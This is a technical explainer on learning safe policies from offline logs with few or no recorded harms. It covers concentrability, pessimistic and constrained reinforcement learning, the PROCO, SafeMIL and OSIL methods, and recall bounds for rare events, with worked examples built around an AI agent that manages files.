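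The probabilities are those that arise when the policy chooses every action. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If μ(s, a) is the share of the log's records with that state and action, the policy's *concentrability coefficient* is

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Suppose an AI agent frees up disk space by archiving or deleting old files. The log holds 10,000 such decisions, 9,900 to archive and 100 to delete.

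| New policy | Ratio for archiving | Ratio for deleting | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always archive | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Delete one time in ten | 0.91 | 10 | 10 |
| Always delete | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Dividing the size of the log by C gives a rough idea of how much of it is useful. For the policy that always deletes, C is 100, so the useful part is 10,000/100 = 100 entries, which are the logged deletions. If the log held a single deletion, C would be 10,000, and if it held none, C would be infinite. *Single-policy concentrability* is the assumption that C is finite for one particular policy, usually the best one.

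*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys what this coefficient implies. Under assumptions discussed below, the error in estimating a policy's value is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. A policy with a C of 100 needs 100 times as much data as one with a C of 1 for the same error.

When a task has many steps, the coefficient C can stay small even when inverse-probability weights become huge. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 20 times and always returns to the same state. The behavior policy that produced the log chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. Weighting whole sequences doubles the weight at every step, so the only useful sequences, those that take the first action every time, get a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. But the first action makes up half the log, so C is only 2. If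 every choice led to a different state instead, there would be about a million possible sequences, and no log could cover all of them well.

An analyst can rarely calculate C exactly, because the occupancy depends on how the world responds to the new policy. The ratio can also be a stricter test than necessary. If risk depends on a weighted sum of known features, the log only has to cover the combinations of features that matter. A policy can then be well covered even if some of its actions never appear in the log. The weighted-sum assumption, like the assumption that risk changes smoothly, helps only if it still holds outside the logged cases.

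### Why pessimism needs less data

Estimating how well each policy would do and picking the best works if the log covers every candidate policy, a condition theorists call *all-policy coverage*. Without that coverage, this method tends to select a policy that only looks good by chance.

Suppose an agent's log records 9,000 uses of a familiar action, 18 of which caused harm, a rate of 0.2 percent. The log also records 20 uses of each of 100 alternatives. If each alternative causes harm 5 percent of the time, about 36 of them will have no recorded harm, because 0.95²⁰ is about 36 percent. A learner that picks the action with the lowest recorded harm rate will choose one of these, which is 25 times as likely to cause harm as the familiar action.

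A *pessimistic* learner compares the worst plausible values instead. To be 95 percent confident that all 101 upper limits hold at once, it would put the risk of the familiar action at no more than about 0.4 percent, and the risk of an alternative with a clean record at no more than about 32 percent. It then chooses the action with the lowest limit. If all the limits hold, then

true risk of the chosen action ≤ its upper limit ≤ the upper limit of the familiar action,

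so the true risk is at most 0.4 percent. This guarantee depends on how well the log covers one good action and not on how badly it covers the other 100. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe the same rule in terms of reward, as choosing the option with the highest *lower confidence bound*.

For tasks with many steps, the learner works with *value functions*, which predict the total future reward from each state and action. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate value function compatible with the log, rates each policy by the lowest prediction among them, and picks the policy with the highest rating. Compared with any policy that the log covers, the chosen policy loses at most about

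V/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(|F| × |Π| / δ) / n).

Here V is the largest possible total reward, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and 1 − δ is the confidence. C is the coefficient of the policy used for comparison. Without pessimism, the formula is the same except that C is the largest coefficient among all candidate policies, and this coefficient may be infinite.

The result requires the set of candidate value functions to include the correct one. For the comparison policy, updating any candidate by adding the next reward to its predicted value of the next state must also produce a function in the set. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 example where this second condition fails and a standard method never settles on an answer, even with infinite data and a simple set of candidates that includes the correct function. Adding candidates can make the condition harder to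 meet, because it applies to the new ones too. A company therefore can't count on a larger neural network to satisfy it.

Pessimism can't make up for missing data. Suppose the log contains no deletions, and deleting is either slightly better than archiving or destroys customers' files. The log looks the same in both situations, so no algorithm can match the best policy in both, however long the log is. Always archiving loses a little in the first situation, always deleting causes a disaster in the second, and deleting some of the time has both problems to a lesser degree. A pessimistic learner archives, accepting the possible small loss to avoid the disaster.

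### Adding a limit on harm

So far, harm has been part of the reward. A company may prefer to set a separate limit, such as asking for the most useful agent that causes harm in at most 0.05 percent of its steps. This is a *constrained* problem, and researchers often solve such problems with *primal-dual* methods, which put a price on harm and repeat two steps:

1. Find the policy with the best reward after subtracting the price of the harm it causes.
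2. Raise the price if that policy breaks the limit, and lower it if the policy stays well within it.

The second step needs an estimate of how much harm the current policy causes. Suppose the penalty on harm starts at zero. The best route is then the 10-minute bridge, which the log doesn't cover. If the learner guesses that the bridge is harmless, the penalty stays at zero and the policy keeps using the bridge. If the learner overestimates the harm of many such policies, the penalty rises too far and the final policy will be needlessly cautious. The log may therefore cover the final policy fully but not the policies the method tries along the way. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, explain that this is why earlier primal-dual methods could in effect require coverage of nearly every policy.

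Their method, PDOCRL, assigns weights to the logged records instead of estimating the harm of each intermediate policy separately. The correct weight for a state and action is d(s, a)/μ(s, a). For example, the policy that deletes one time in ten gives each logged deletion a weight of 10 and each logged archiving a weight of 0.91. The policy's reward and harm are then weighted averages over the logged records. The method excludes weights above a limit C\* and checks that the weights are consistent with how states follow one another.

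Earlier methods of this kind first found the weights, then trained a policy to imitate the weighted records. Ko and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions where the imitation step has a fixed chance of producing a bad policy, even though the weights are good enough to give the best policy if the log's true distribution is known. PDOCRL avoids this problem by optimizing the policy and the weights together.

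The guarantee requires that:

- at least one policy satisfies every limit with some margin;
- the log covers an optimal policy, and the analyst knows an upper limit C\* on its concentrability coefficient;
- the candidate weights include the correct ones for that policy;
- the candidate value functions include the correct ones for *every* candidate policy, along with certain combinations of them.

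Ko and colleagues call the last condition strong and show that without it, the optimization can settle on a suboptimal policy even when the best one is available. The second condition is also awkward, because C\* limits a quantity that the analyst usually can't calculate.

Under these conditions, the final policy's reward is at most ε below the best, and the policy exceeds each limit by at most ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about (C\*/ε)² records. With a C\* of 10, the 900,000 executed actions in log A would give an ε of about 1 percentage point, which is 21 times the log's harm rate. Reducing ε to 0.01 percentage points would take 10 billion records. The theory shows that a learner doesn't need data on every policy, but for rare harm the guarantee is too loose to be useful at realistic log sizes.

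In tests on eight simulated robot tasks, PDOCRL was the only one of eight methods that stayed within the cost limit on every task, and its average cost was 30 percent of the limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a penalty for harm to standard offline learners, averaged more than three times the limit. The tests don't show whether poor coverage of intermediate policies caused this. But PDOCRL earned the lowest average reward, 0.30 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards for each task, and on three tasks its reward was about 0 or lower. A much simpler method, imitating only the safe trajectories in the data, averaged a reward of 0.52 at 82 percent of the cost limit, though it didn't stay within the limit on every task.

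### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

The methods above need records of harm. If a log contains only safe behavior, a learner can treat anything missing from the log as unsafe. Some algorithms keep the new policy close to the behavior policy, and others rule out rarely logged actions or lower their predicted value. A common penalty is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of times the action appears in the log for a given state. An action with one record gets 100 times the penalty of an action with 10,000.

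The penalty for leaving the logged states and actions has to be large. Suppose leaving them could increase the total reward by at most G, and the learner subtracts M if the policy leaves. A policy that leaves with probability p gains at most G and loses pM on average, so it can score higher than a policy that stays only if p is less than G/M. To keep p below 0.1 percent, M must be at least 1,000 times G.

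Penalties also affect earlier decisions, since a state's value depends on the rewards and penalties that come after it. If someone always halts a robot just before a collision, when it is already moving too fast to brake, every possible continuation is missing from the log. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to this state and to earlier actions that lead there, so it can learn to avoid the inevitable-failure set even if the log contains no collisions.

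A policy trained to imitate the log one action at a time doesn't have this protection. Each action may be common in the log, but the sequence may lead to a state the log doesn't cover.

### Good behavior from the wrong reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this effect can make the reward almost irrelevant. They trained pessimistic algorithms with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the correct reward. On many standard datasets, the resulting policies still performed well and avoided accidents. They call the tendency to stay within the logged data a "survival instinct".

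Their theorem gives conditions under which this happens. For safety, the main ones are:

- Every state in the log is safe.
- Some policy can stay within the logged states and actions indefinitely.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough about everything else.

With enough data and under some technical conditions, the learned policy has only a small chance of ever leaving the logged states, whatever reward it was trained on. This chance shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the log grows.

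Good performance on the real task also requires what Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*. Among the policies that stay within the log, those that do best on the wrong reward must also do nearly as well as possible on the correct one. If the log comes from an optimal expert, this holds for any reward, because a policy can stay within the log only by acting like the expert. It can also hold when the logged behavior is clumsy, if someone cuts bad attempts short so that longer records show better behavior.

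In a small grid world, the correct reward was +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. The log came from a poor behavior policy, and recording stopped early whenever that policy touched lava. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm, which gives the lowest possible value to any attempt that ends early, learned the same policy with each of three wrong rewards. It reached the key every time, because that was the surest way to stay within the log. A policy that imitated the log failed at the task.

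The researchers then trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Many of the tests used simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". An attempt by the hopper or walker ends when it falls, while the half-cheetah's attempts always run for the full time. The table shows scores on the correct task, where 100 is roughly expert performance. ATAC is provably pessimistic, while CQL is a popular algorithm that the researchers' proofs don't cover. The mixed hopper log comes from many policies.

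| Robot, log and algorithm | Logged behavior | Correct reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill, ATAC | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, medium skill, ATAC | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, mixed, ATAC | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert, ATAC | 64 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Walker, medium skill, CQL | 62 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

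In the medium-skill hopper log, the robot lasted an average of 457 steps before falling. ATAC agents trained on the wrong rewards lasted at least 997 of a possible 1,000 steps. The mixed log contained more ways to avoid falling, so avoiding falls narrowed down the agent's movement less, and the reward mattered more. Half-cheetah records all have the same length, so length can't indicate better behavior. CQL did far worse than the logged behavior when trained on the wrong reward, so an algorithm isn't safe just because it was designed for offline data.

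The way the algorithms were tuned makes the results weaker evidence about safety. The researchers set each algorithm's level of pessimism separately for each log and reward, by running trial policies and measuring their scores on the correct task. A company with only a fixed log couldn't do this, and the tuning reintroduces some information about the correct reward.

They also deleted the moments when the hopper and walker fell. If the log had included falls as final states, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. In a set of robot-arm tasks, they instead marked success as a permanent final state, so reaching the goal counted as surviving forever. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 83 to 92 percent of the time with the wrong rewards, compared with 58 percent for imitation. The original version of these tasks doesn't mark success this way and generally has no positive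 bias. Whether pessimism leads to good behavior can therefore depend on how the log records endings.

A more direct test of safety used 16 driving and navigation tasks. The researchers deleted every step with a recorded cost and trained on the rest, this time with the correct reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, and a second pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, on 6. For comparison, the researchers reported the best result on each task from several methods that had also learned from the unsafe steps. These best results met the limit on 7 tasks. The simple approach was therefore competitive but far from reliably safe. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

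Another reason for doubt is that existing methods, as Xue and colleagues later observed, treat every logged state as equally safe, even though a crash may already be unavoidable in some of them. In theory, a sufficiently pessimistic learner would avoid such states because the log contains no way to continue from them, but a neural network may extrapolate from similar states and predict a harmless continuation. Li and colleagues' theorem is best read as describing what an ideal learner would do, and their results as evidence that real algorithms sometimes come close.

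### What this kind of caution costs

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid improvements. If the company installs a safer backup tool after the log ends, the agent won't use it. Later logs won't show the tool being used either, so retraining on them won't correct the mistake. PDOCRL's low rewards show that a method can be too cautious even when it has records of harm. A more varied log would give the agent more freedom but less protection against a badly chosen reward, as the mixed hopper log shows.

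Pessimism also doesn't help in situations that aren't in the log. If a flood closes the usual road, every action open to the driver is outside the log and gets a large penalty, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them. The theorem doesn't apply here, because no policy can stay within the logged states. An attacker who controls what an AI agent reads may be able to create such a situation. The company can tell the agent to stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar, but this helps only if stopping is safe, which it may not be for a car on a highway.

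The most serious problem arises when the logged behavior is unsafe. The penalty that protects an agent from a bad reward will then keep it from abandoning that behavior, even if the company corrects the reward. Li and colleagues warn that the same effect can preserve social biases in the data.

They also suggest that filtering out the unsafe states is an easy way to make a log safe. This works if the recorded state and action determine whether harm follows. Otherwise, the filter leaves only the harmless instances of a common action, such as emailing outsiders in log C, and the learner sends those emails freely. The theory assumes that an action's outcomes in the log are representative of its later outcomes, and filtering makes this false.

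A gate that uses hidden information has the same effect. A new policy that carries out the look-alike requests from the earlier example would seem perfectly covered, with a C of 1 and a harm rate of 1.9 percent, but without the gate the rate would be 20 percent. The log records the combined results of the agent and the gate, so a company that trains a policy on it should keep the gate in place.

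## Adding knowledge of unsafe cases from outside the log

In the earlier example, we could work out the car's stopping distance without any record of a crash, because we knew what counts as harm (hitting the wall) and how the brakes work. Engineers often have similar knowledge that isn't in their logs. It may be a written safety rule, a *dynamics model* that predicts the result of an action, or a few examples of bad behavior from elsewhere.

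Xue and colleagues use all three in PROCO, a method for learning a policy from data with few or no violations. It starts with a safety rule in plain English, up to 100 unsafe samples, and a log of safe behavior that includes rewards.

### Turning a written rule into a cost function

A *cost function* here is a short program that reads a state and returns 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. In PROCO, a language model writes this program from the rule and a description of what each number in the state means. PROCO prompts the model to make the function stricter than the rule requires, so that it also flags states close to a violation.

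PROCO then tests the function. It must flag all the unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 percent of the logged states, even though all the logged states are safe. If the function fails, PROCO returns the result to the language model, which revises the function, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO keeps the one that catches the most unsafe samples and comes closest to the target range.

In one task, a simulated robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 meters from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first function flagged states within 0.3 meters of a hazard or 0.45 meters of a pillar, which were only 2 percent of the safe states. The second used distances of 0.6 and 0.75 meters and flagged 40 percent of them. The third used intermediate distances of 0.45 and 0.6 meters.

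The unsafe samples can also reveal violations that the log misses. A walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34, but the log stored its speed only at the end of each time step, so the robot could exceed the limit during a step and still appear to comply. A function with a 5 percent safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10 percent margin caught 99. The language model then widened the margin to 15 percent.

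### Finding states that are already doomed

The cost function identifies harmful and near-harmful states, but PROCO also has to find the rest of the inevitable-failure set, the states that are safe now but lead to a violation whatever actions follow. To find them, it trains seven dynamics models on the log and keeps the five most accurate. It starts from logged states, takes the current policy's action with some random noise added, and simulates one step. To be cautious, it keeps the step as a synthetic unsafe example if any of the five models predicts an unsafe next state, and discards it otherwise.

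PROCO then works backward from the unsafe states. Let h(s) be −1 if the state s is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. (Any negative and positive number would do.) The danger of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{h(s), V(s′)},

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the danger of the best action available there. For simulated steps, PROCO uses the highest V among the models' predictions. If V(s) is positive, even the best action leads to harm, so s belongs to the inevitable-failure set.

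Without outside knowledge, if no state in the data is unsafe, h is −1 everywhere, so the formula gives Q = −1 as well, even a moment before a crash.

### What the proofs assume

The first theorem guarantees that PROCO recognizes every doomed state if two assumptions hold:

- There is a fixed number of steps within which every doomed state leads to harm, whatever the agent does.
- For every state and action, at least one of the dynamics models predicts the true next state.

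The discount factor γ must also be close enough to 1. If harm is t steps away, the danger is 2γᵗ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive up to 68 steps before harm and negative any earlier, so the method would miss a state where harm is unavoidable but further away.

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics models are rarely that accurate. Their second theorem allows an error δ at each step, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. (The paper states δ for another measure, the KL divergence, but the proof needs this one.) With h at −1 and 1, the danger of a state that is certain to lead to harm in t steps is then at least

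2γᵗ − 1 − 2γᵗtδ.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, this is positive up to nine steps before the harm. A strict cost function helps because it flags states earlier, so a doomed state is fewer steps from a flagged state.

Both theorems concern only doomed states that the method might miss. They don't limit how many safe states it wrongly flags, so a method that flagged every state would satisfy them.

A third theorem holds however accurate the models are. It states that, for logged states, adding PROCO to another algorithm either doesn't lower the estimated danger or leaves it above zero. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO won't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. But the policy can still become less safe for other reasons, as some of their results show.

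### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues ran experiments on 17 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In 12 of them, a robot must navigate while avoiding hazards, and in the other five, it must run or swim within a speed limit. They removed all unsafe data from the logs and set aside 100 unsafe samples per task to test the cost functions. They counted a policy as safe if it averaged at most 10 unsafe time steps per attempt.

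The experiments added PROCO to three existing algorithms. FISOR maximizes reward in states it classifies as safe and minimizes violations elsewhere. CAPS proposes several actions and picks a rewarding one that meets the safety limit. LSPC learns to generate only safe actions, then searches for the most rewarding of them. Rewards in the table are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in a task's data and 1 is the highest.

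| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Unsafe steps, alone | Unsafe steps, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 107 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 50 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 70 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Behavior cloning, which imitates the log, was not safe on any of the tasks, with 44 unsafe steps per attempt and a reward of 0.36. FISOR did worse than behavior cloning because its estimate of danger was the same everywhere and so did not limit its pursuit of reward.

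PROCO made all three algorithms much safer on average, but the robots often accomplished little. With FISOR plus PROCO, the reward was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks and near zero on several of those. On the two-legged walking task, CAPS and LSPC were safe alone but became unsafe with PROCO. Unsafe steps rose from 4 to 28 for CAPS and from 0 to 21 for LSPC.

### Which parts of the method matter

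The next table shows FISOR with parts of PROCO removed.

| Version | Unsafe steps | Safe tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR alone | 107 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cost function applied only to logged states | 13 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Cost function applied only to simulated steps | 10 | 9 | 0.17 |
| No instruction to be strict | 15 | 10 | 0.17 |
| No tests of the cost function | 15 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Full method | 6 | 15 | 0.14 |

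Using the cost function in either way removes about 90 percent of the unsafe steps, so most of the improvement comes from the written rule. The dynamics model raises the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15. The tests also matter, but no version drops the 100 unsafe samples while keeping the check on safe states, so we can't tell how much those samples contributed or how well PROCO would work for a company that has none.

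Simulating five steps instead of one raised the average to 44 unsafe steps. The results got worse only on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics models were less accurate. The five speed-limit tasks stayed within the limit. The choice of language model mattered less. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both led to about 6 unsafe steps, and DeepSeek R1 to about 10. All three models are from 2025. Newer ones would probably write better functions, but they can't supply a hazard that the rule leaves out or a measurement that the log never stored.

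Xue and colleagues also put unsafe data back into the logs. With 10 percent of it restored, FISOR alone still averaged about 69 unsafe steps, compared with 7 or 8 with PROCO. Adding more unsafe data made PROCO's policies moderately less safe, probably because they partly imitate the log. With all of it restored, FISOR alone earned more reward than PROCO but broke the rules more often. Outside knowledge may therefore still be necessary when a log contains some violations.

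### Why safe data did not make these algorithms safe

Under certain conditions, according to the survival-instinct theorem of Li and colleagues, a pessimistic learner trained on safe data stays safe whatever its reward. These failures seem to contradict the theorem, but the failed algorithms or their data may not meet its conditions.

The algorithm must be pessimistic enough about everything outside the log. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms meet this condition, but they don't prove it for behavior cloning, FISOR, CAPS or LSPC. The last three avoid unfamiliar actions by staying close to the logged behavior, and their main protection against harm is an estimate of cost, which is useless when every recorded cost is zero.

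At least one policy must also be able to stay within the logged states and actions indefinitely. Deleting violations can make this impossible by cutting the log into fragments. *SafeMIL*, which uses the same family of datasets, selected attempts with low cost and good reward as examples of safe behavior, and even these had average costs of 10 to 16 on its six tasks. A policy might join safe fragments from different attempts into one long safe path, but neither group checked whether this was possible.

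Finally, the learner must handle interrupted records correctly. An ideal pessimistic learner avoids actions that lead to a break in the log, but behavior cloning copies them. Li and colleagues note that imitation would need complete trajectories to be safe.

The two papers also define "safe" differently. Li and colleagues allowed a cost of 34.29 per attempt, more than three times the limit of 10 in the PROCO experiments. Here are both papers' results for the 12 navigation tasks they share, on the same cost scale.

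| Method | Mean cost per attempt | Tasks within a limit of 10 | Tasks within a limit of 34.29 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 118 | 0 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Behavior cloning | 42 | 0 | 5 | 0.22 |
| PSPI | 37 | 0 | 6 | 0.21 |
| ATAC | 36 | 0 | 9 | 0.22 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0.09 |

The comparison is rough because the two groups filtered the data separately and may have scaled rewards slightly differently. Li and colleagues also chose settings by running trial policies. Even so, the provably pessimistic algorithms did only slightly better than imitation, and neither met the stricter limit on any task.

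The theorem and the experiments are therefore compatible. But Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safe data make specialized safety methods unnecessary. This would be true for an ideal learner whose log contains a complete safe way to behave. In practice, a written rule made a much larger difference on these tasks than pessimism did.

### Safe data from unsafe policies

A log with its violations deleted still differs from a careful operator's log. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) reports that, in the same benchmark family, trajectories earning at least half the maximum reward have average costs of 39 to 130 per attempt, depending on the task. The policies that produced these trajectories broke the rules often, so many of the safe states left after deletion probably come from just before or after a violation.

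This probably makes safe-only logs look more dangerous than they usually are. Imitating a driver who keeps ten meters from every hazard is safer than imitating the safe moments of a driver who often hits them. The failure of behavior cloning on all 17 tasks therefore doesn't mean it would fail on a careful operator's log.

The same data may also make PROCO look better than it would be in practice. Its dynamics models learned from many states close to hazards, where their predictions matter most. A careful operator's log has few such states, so the models would have to extrapolate.

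The margin that results from flagging 10 to 30 percent of safe states also depends on the operator's habits. In the box-pushing task, the limit was 0.45 meters from a hazard because the robots spent so much time nearby. If a robot had never come within two meters of a hazard, the function would have to flag states more than two meters away to reach 10 percent. PROCO could then treat the operator's caution as part of the rule and learn a needlessly conservative policy. An engineer could avoid this by setting the margin from known braking distances or sensor errors instead of from the log.

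For the AI agent in the running example, a language model could turn a rule such as "never send customer data to outside addresses" into a program that checks logged emails. The rule has to refer to something the log records, so the program can't detect harm that depends on a web page the log doesn't store. Using the program to block actions before they run would be a mistake, because a program that flags 10 to 30 percent of the 900,000 executed actions would block 90,000 to 270,000 of them, nearly all harmless.

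### Learning from whole trajectories marked as bad

People can sometimes recognize bad behavior even when they can't write a rule for it. *SafeMIL* assumes a small set of trajectories labeled unsafe and a larger unlabeled set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. The labels don't have to identify which steps were unsafe, and the method needs no record of rewards or costs.

It builds on *multiple-instance learning*, where examples come in groups called bags and only the bag has a label. A bag is positive if at least one member is positive, and negative otherwise. An incident report provides this kind of label when it identifies a session of 50 actions but not the action that did the harm. The learner has to work out which actions distinguish harmful sessions from the others.

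*SafeMIL* makes each bag from several trajectories instead of several actions. Here "positive" means that the bag contains at least one *safe* trajectory. Bags drawn from the marked set are all negative. If a share α of the unlabeled trajectories is safe, a bag of K of them is positive with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

With α at 5 percent, this is 34 percent for a bag of 8 and 99.9 percent for a bag of 128, the size used in the main experiments.

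The method then works as follows:

1. Draw one bag from the marked set and one from the unlabeled set.
2. Score each bag by adding up the estimated costs of all its steps and dividing by K.
3. Adjust the cost estimates so that the marked bag tends to get the higher score, and repeat with new bags.
4. Imitate the unlabeled trajectories, giving much less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

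The paper's theorem gives the formula above as the probability that the marked bag has the higher score, assuming all marked trajectories have similar costs. If their costs vary, large bags still help because the differences average out. In practice, *SafeMIL* uses fragments of 5 or 10 steps. Some fragments from the marked set are harmless, but large bags average out these errors too.

With 50 marked and 200 unlabeled trajectories per task, *SafeMIL* had the lowest average cost of five methods on four of six tasks. The paper reports each method's excess cost over a reference policy that learned from the true rewards and costs. On a swimming task, the excess was 10 for *SafeMIL*, 60 for the next best method and 90 for plain imitation. But on a circling task, *SafeMIL*'s excess was 39 and a competing method's was 5. On a task where the robot moves to a series of goals, *SafeMIL*'s excess in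 the worst fifth of runs was 41, not much better than imitation's 49.

The headline claim that *SafeMIL* is 3.7 times better than the best competitor refers to these excess costs, so it doesn't mean 3.7 times fewer violations. For instance, if the reference policy had a cost of 20, excess costs of 1 and 7 would mean total costs of 21 and 27.

### Allowing for degrees of harm

The *SafeMIL* tests used mainly clear cases. The marked trajectories had 7 to 27 times the average cost of the safe ones, and the unlabeled set contained both kinds but few trajectories in between. OSIL, from the same researchers, allows trajectories of every cost level in the unlabeled set, as long as nearly all of them earn high rewards.

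OSIL also learns costs by comparing marked fragments with unlabeled ones. A second training objective gives nearby steps of a trajectory similar internal representations. Removing it made the policies less safe on most tasks. OSIL then estimates the long-term cost of each action and trains a policy to imitate the unlabeled data while keeping that cost low. If the policy's first actions have a higher estimated cost than those in the log, OSIL increases the penalty on cost. Unlike *SafeMIL*, which only changes the weight of each logged trajectory, OSIL can also push the policy toward less costly actions than the logged ones.

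Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy close to the logged behavior can't lose much reward. They have no similar guarantee for safety, which depends on whether the learned costs are right. The learned costs closely tracked the true total cost of each trajectory on three of six tasks, but only partly on the other three. Averaged over all six tasks, the best competing method's cost was nearly 2.8 times OSIL's, on a scale where 0 is again the cost of a fully informed reference policy.

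On the circling task, Burnwal and colleagues also reduced the number of marked trajectories from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. OSIL became less safe with each reduction but still outperformed the other methods. It also outperformed them when 20 percent of the marked trajectories were ordinary ones marked by mistake, although it became less safe as the number of errors grew.

Even five trajectories contain a lot of information about harm. Those in the circling task had an average cost of 248, so if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, five of them contain about 1,240 unsafe steps. By the same count, the 50 marked trajectories in the *SafeMIL* experiments contain between 4,400 and 16,000, depending on the task. PROCO used at most 100 unsafe samples, but it also had a written rule. The 90 reports in log B are closer to PROCO's 100 samples than to 50 long trajectories full of violations, so the *SafeMIL*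 and OSIL results don't show that either method could learn from them.

The marked examples also need to be specifically of unsafe behavior. When Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward trajectories to the marked set, and allowed them in the unlabeled set too, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. A robot can fail to earn rewards in many ways, such as standing still or wandering off, and the marked set was too small to cover them all and still represent the dangerous behavior well. A company would create the same problem if it trained on all complaints about its agent together, whether the agent leaked data or was merely unhelpful. It should first separate out the harmful cases and check that they include every kind of harm it wants the agent to avoid.

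## Guarantees on missed harm when unsafe examples are few

A company needs to know how much harm its detector of harmful actions misses, regardless of how it built the detector. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that a detector flags, and a *recall guarantee* is a lower limit on that share at a stated confidence. A company can obtain a guarantee by searching unflagged actions for missed harm or by testing the detector on known harms, but both methods are difficult when harm is rare.

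### Why more safe records add so little

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether harmful commands tend to be longer than safe ones. The variance of the estimated difference between the two averages is

σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₀,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and safe actions, and σ² is the variance of command length within each group. Log A has 450 harmful and 899,550 safe actions, so the first term is about 2,000 times the second. Ten million more safe actions would reduce the variance by less than 0.05 percent. Ten times as many harmful ones would reduce it by about 90 percent.

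Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, give an example in which a feature is 0.2 standard deviations higher on average in rare events than in other cases. When they kept the number of rare events at 100 and raised the total number of records from 200 to 2,000, the chance of detecting the difference leveled off well below 100 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the formula above gives a chance of about 29 percent with 200 records and 50 percent with 2,000, and a limit of 52 percent however many ordinary records are added. If half of the 2,000 records were events, the chance would be over 99 percent.

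*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a similar result for logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how risk depends on recorded features. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, so it depends on the number of events, not the size of the dataset. An analyst can therefore discard most of the safe records with almost no loss of precision. Keeping 45,000 safe actions from log A, or 100 for each harmful one, would raise the variance in the formula above by only 1 percent. Wang also shows that copying the harmful records until the two classes balance, as some analysts do, can make the estimates worse.

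Discarding safe records at random does more damage when the feature of interest is also rare. Log A contains 2,500 database deletions, 50 of them harmful. If the analyst keeps a random 45,000 safe actions, only about 120 safe deletions remain, and the variance of the estimated log-odds of harm from a deletion rises by 38 percent. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) calls the combination of rare events and rare features "double rarity". When events are very scarce, it recommends keeping all of them and choosing the other records by a score designed to preserve rare features. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (2026) adds that a shortage of events makes it hard to tell which features belong in the model.

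The safe records are still useful for measuring false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of the 900,000 executed actions in log A, including 400 of the 450 harmful ones. It flags 1.07 percent of the safe actions, with a sampling uncertainty of about 0.02 percentage points. Its recall is 89 percent, with an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points.

### What a record without harm proves

If each of n independent cases has a risk p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

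(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, when n is above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can be 95 percent confident only that its risk is below about 3 percent.

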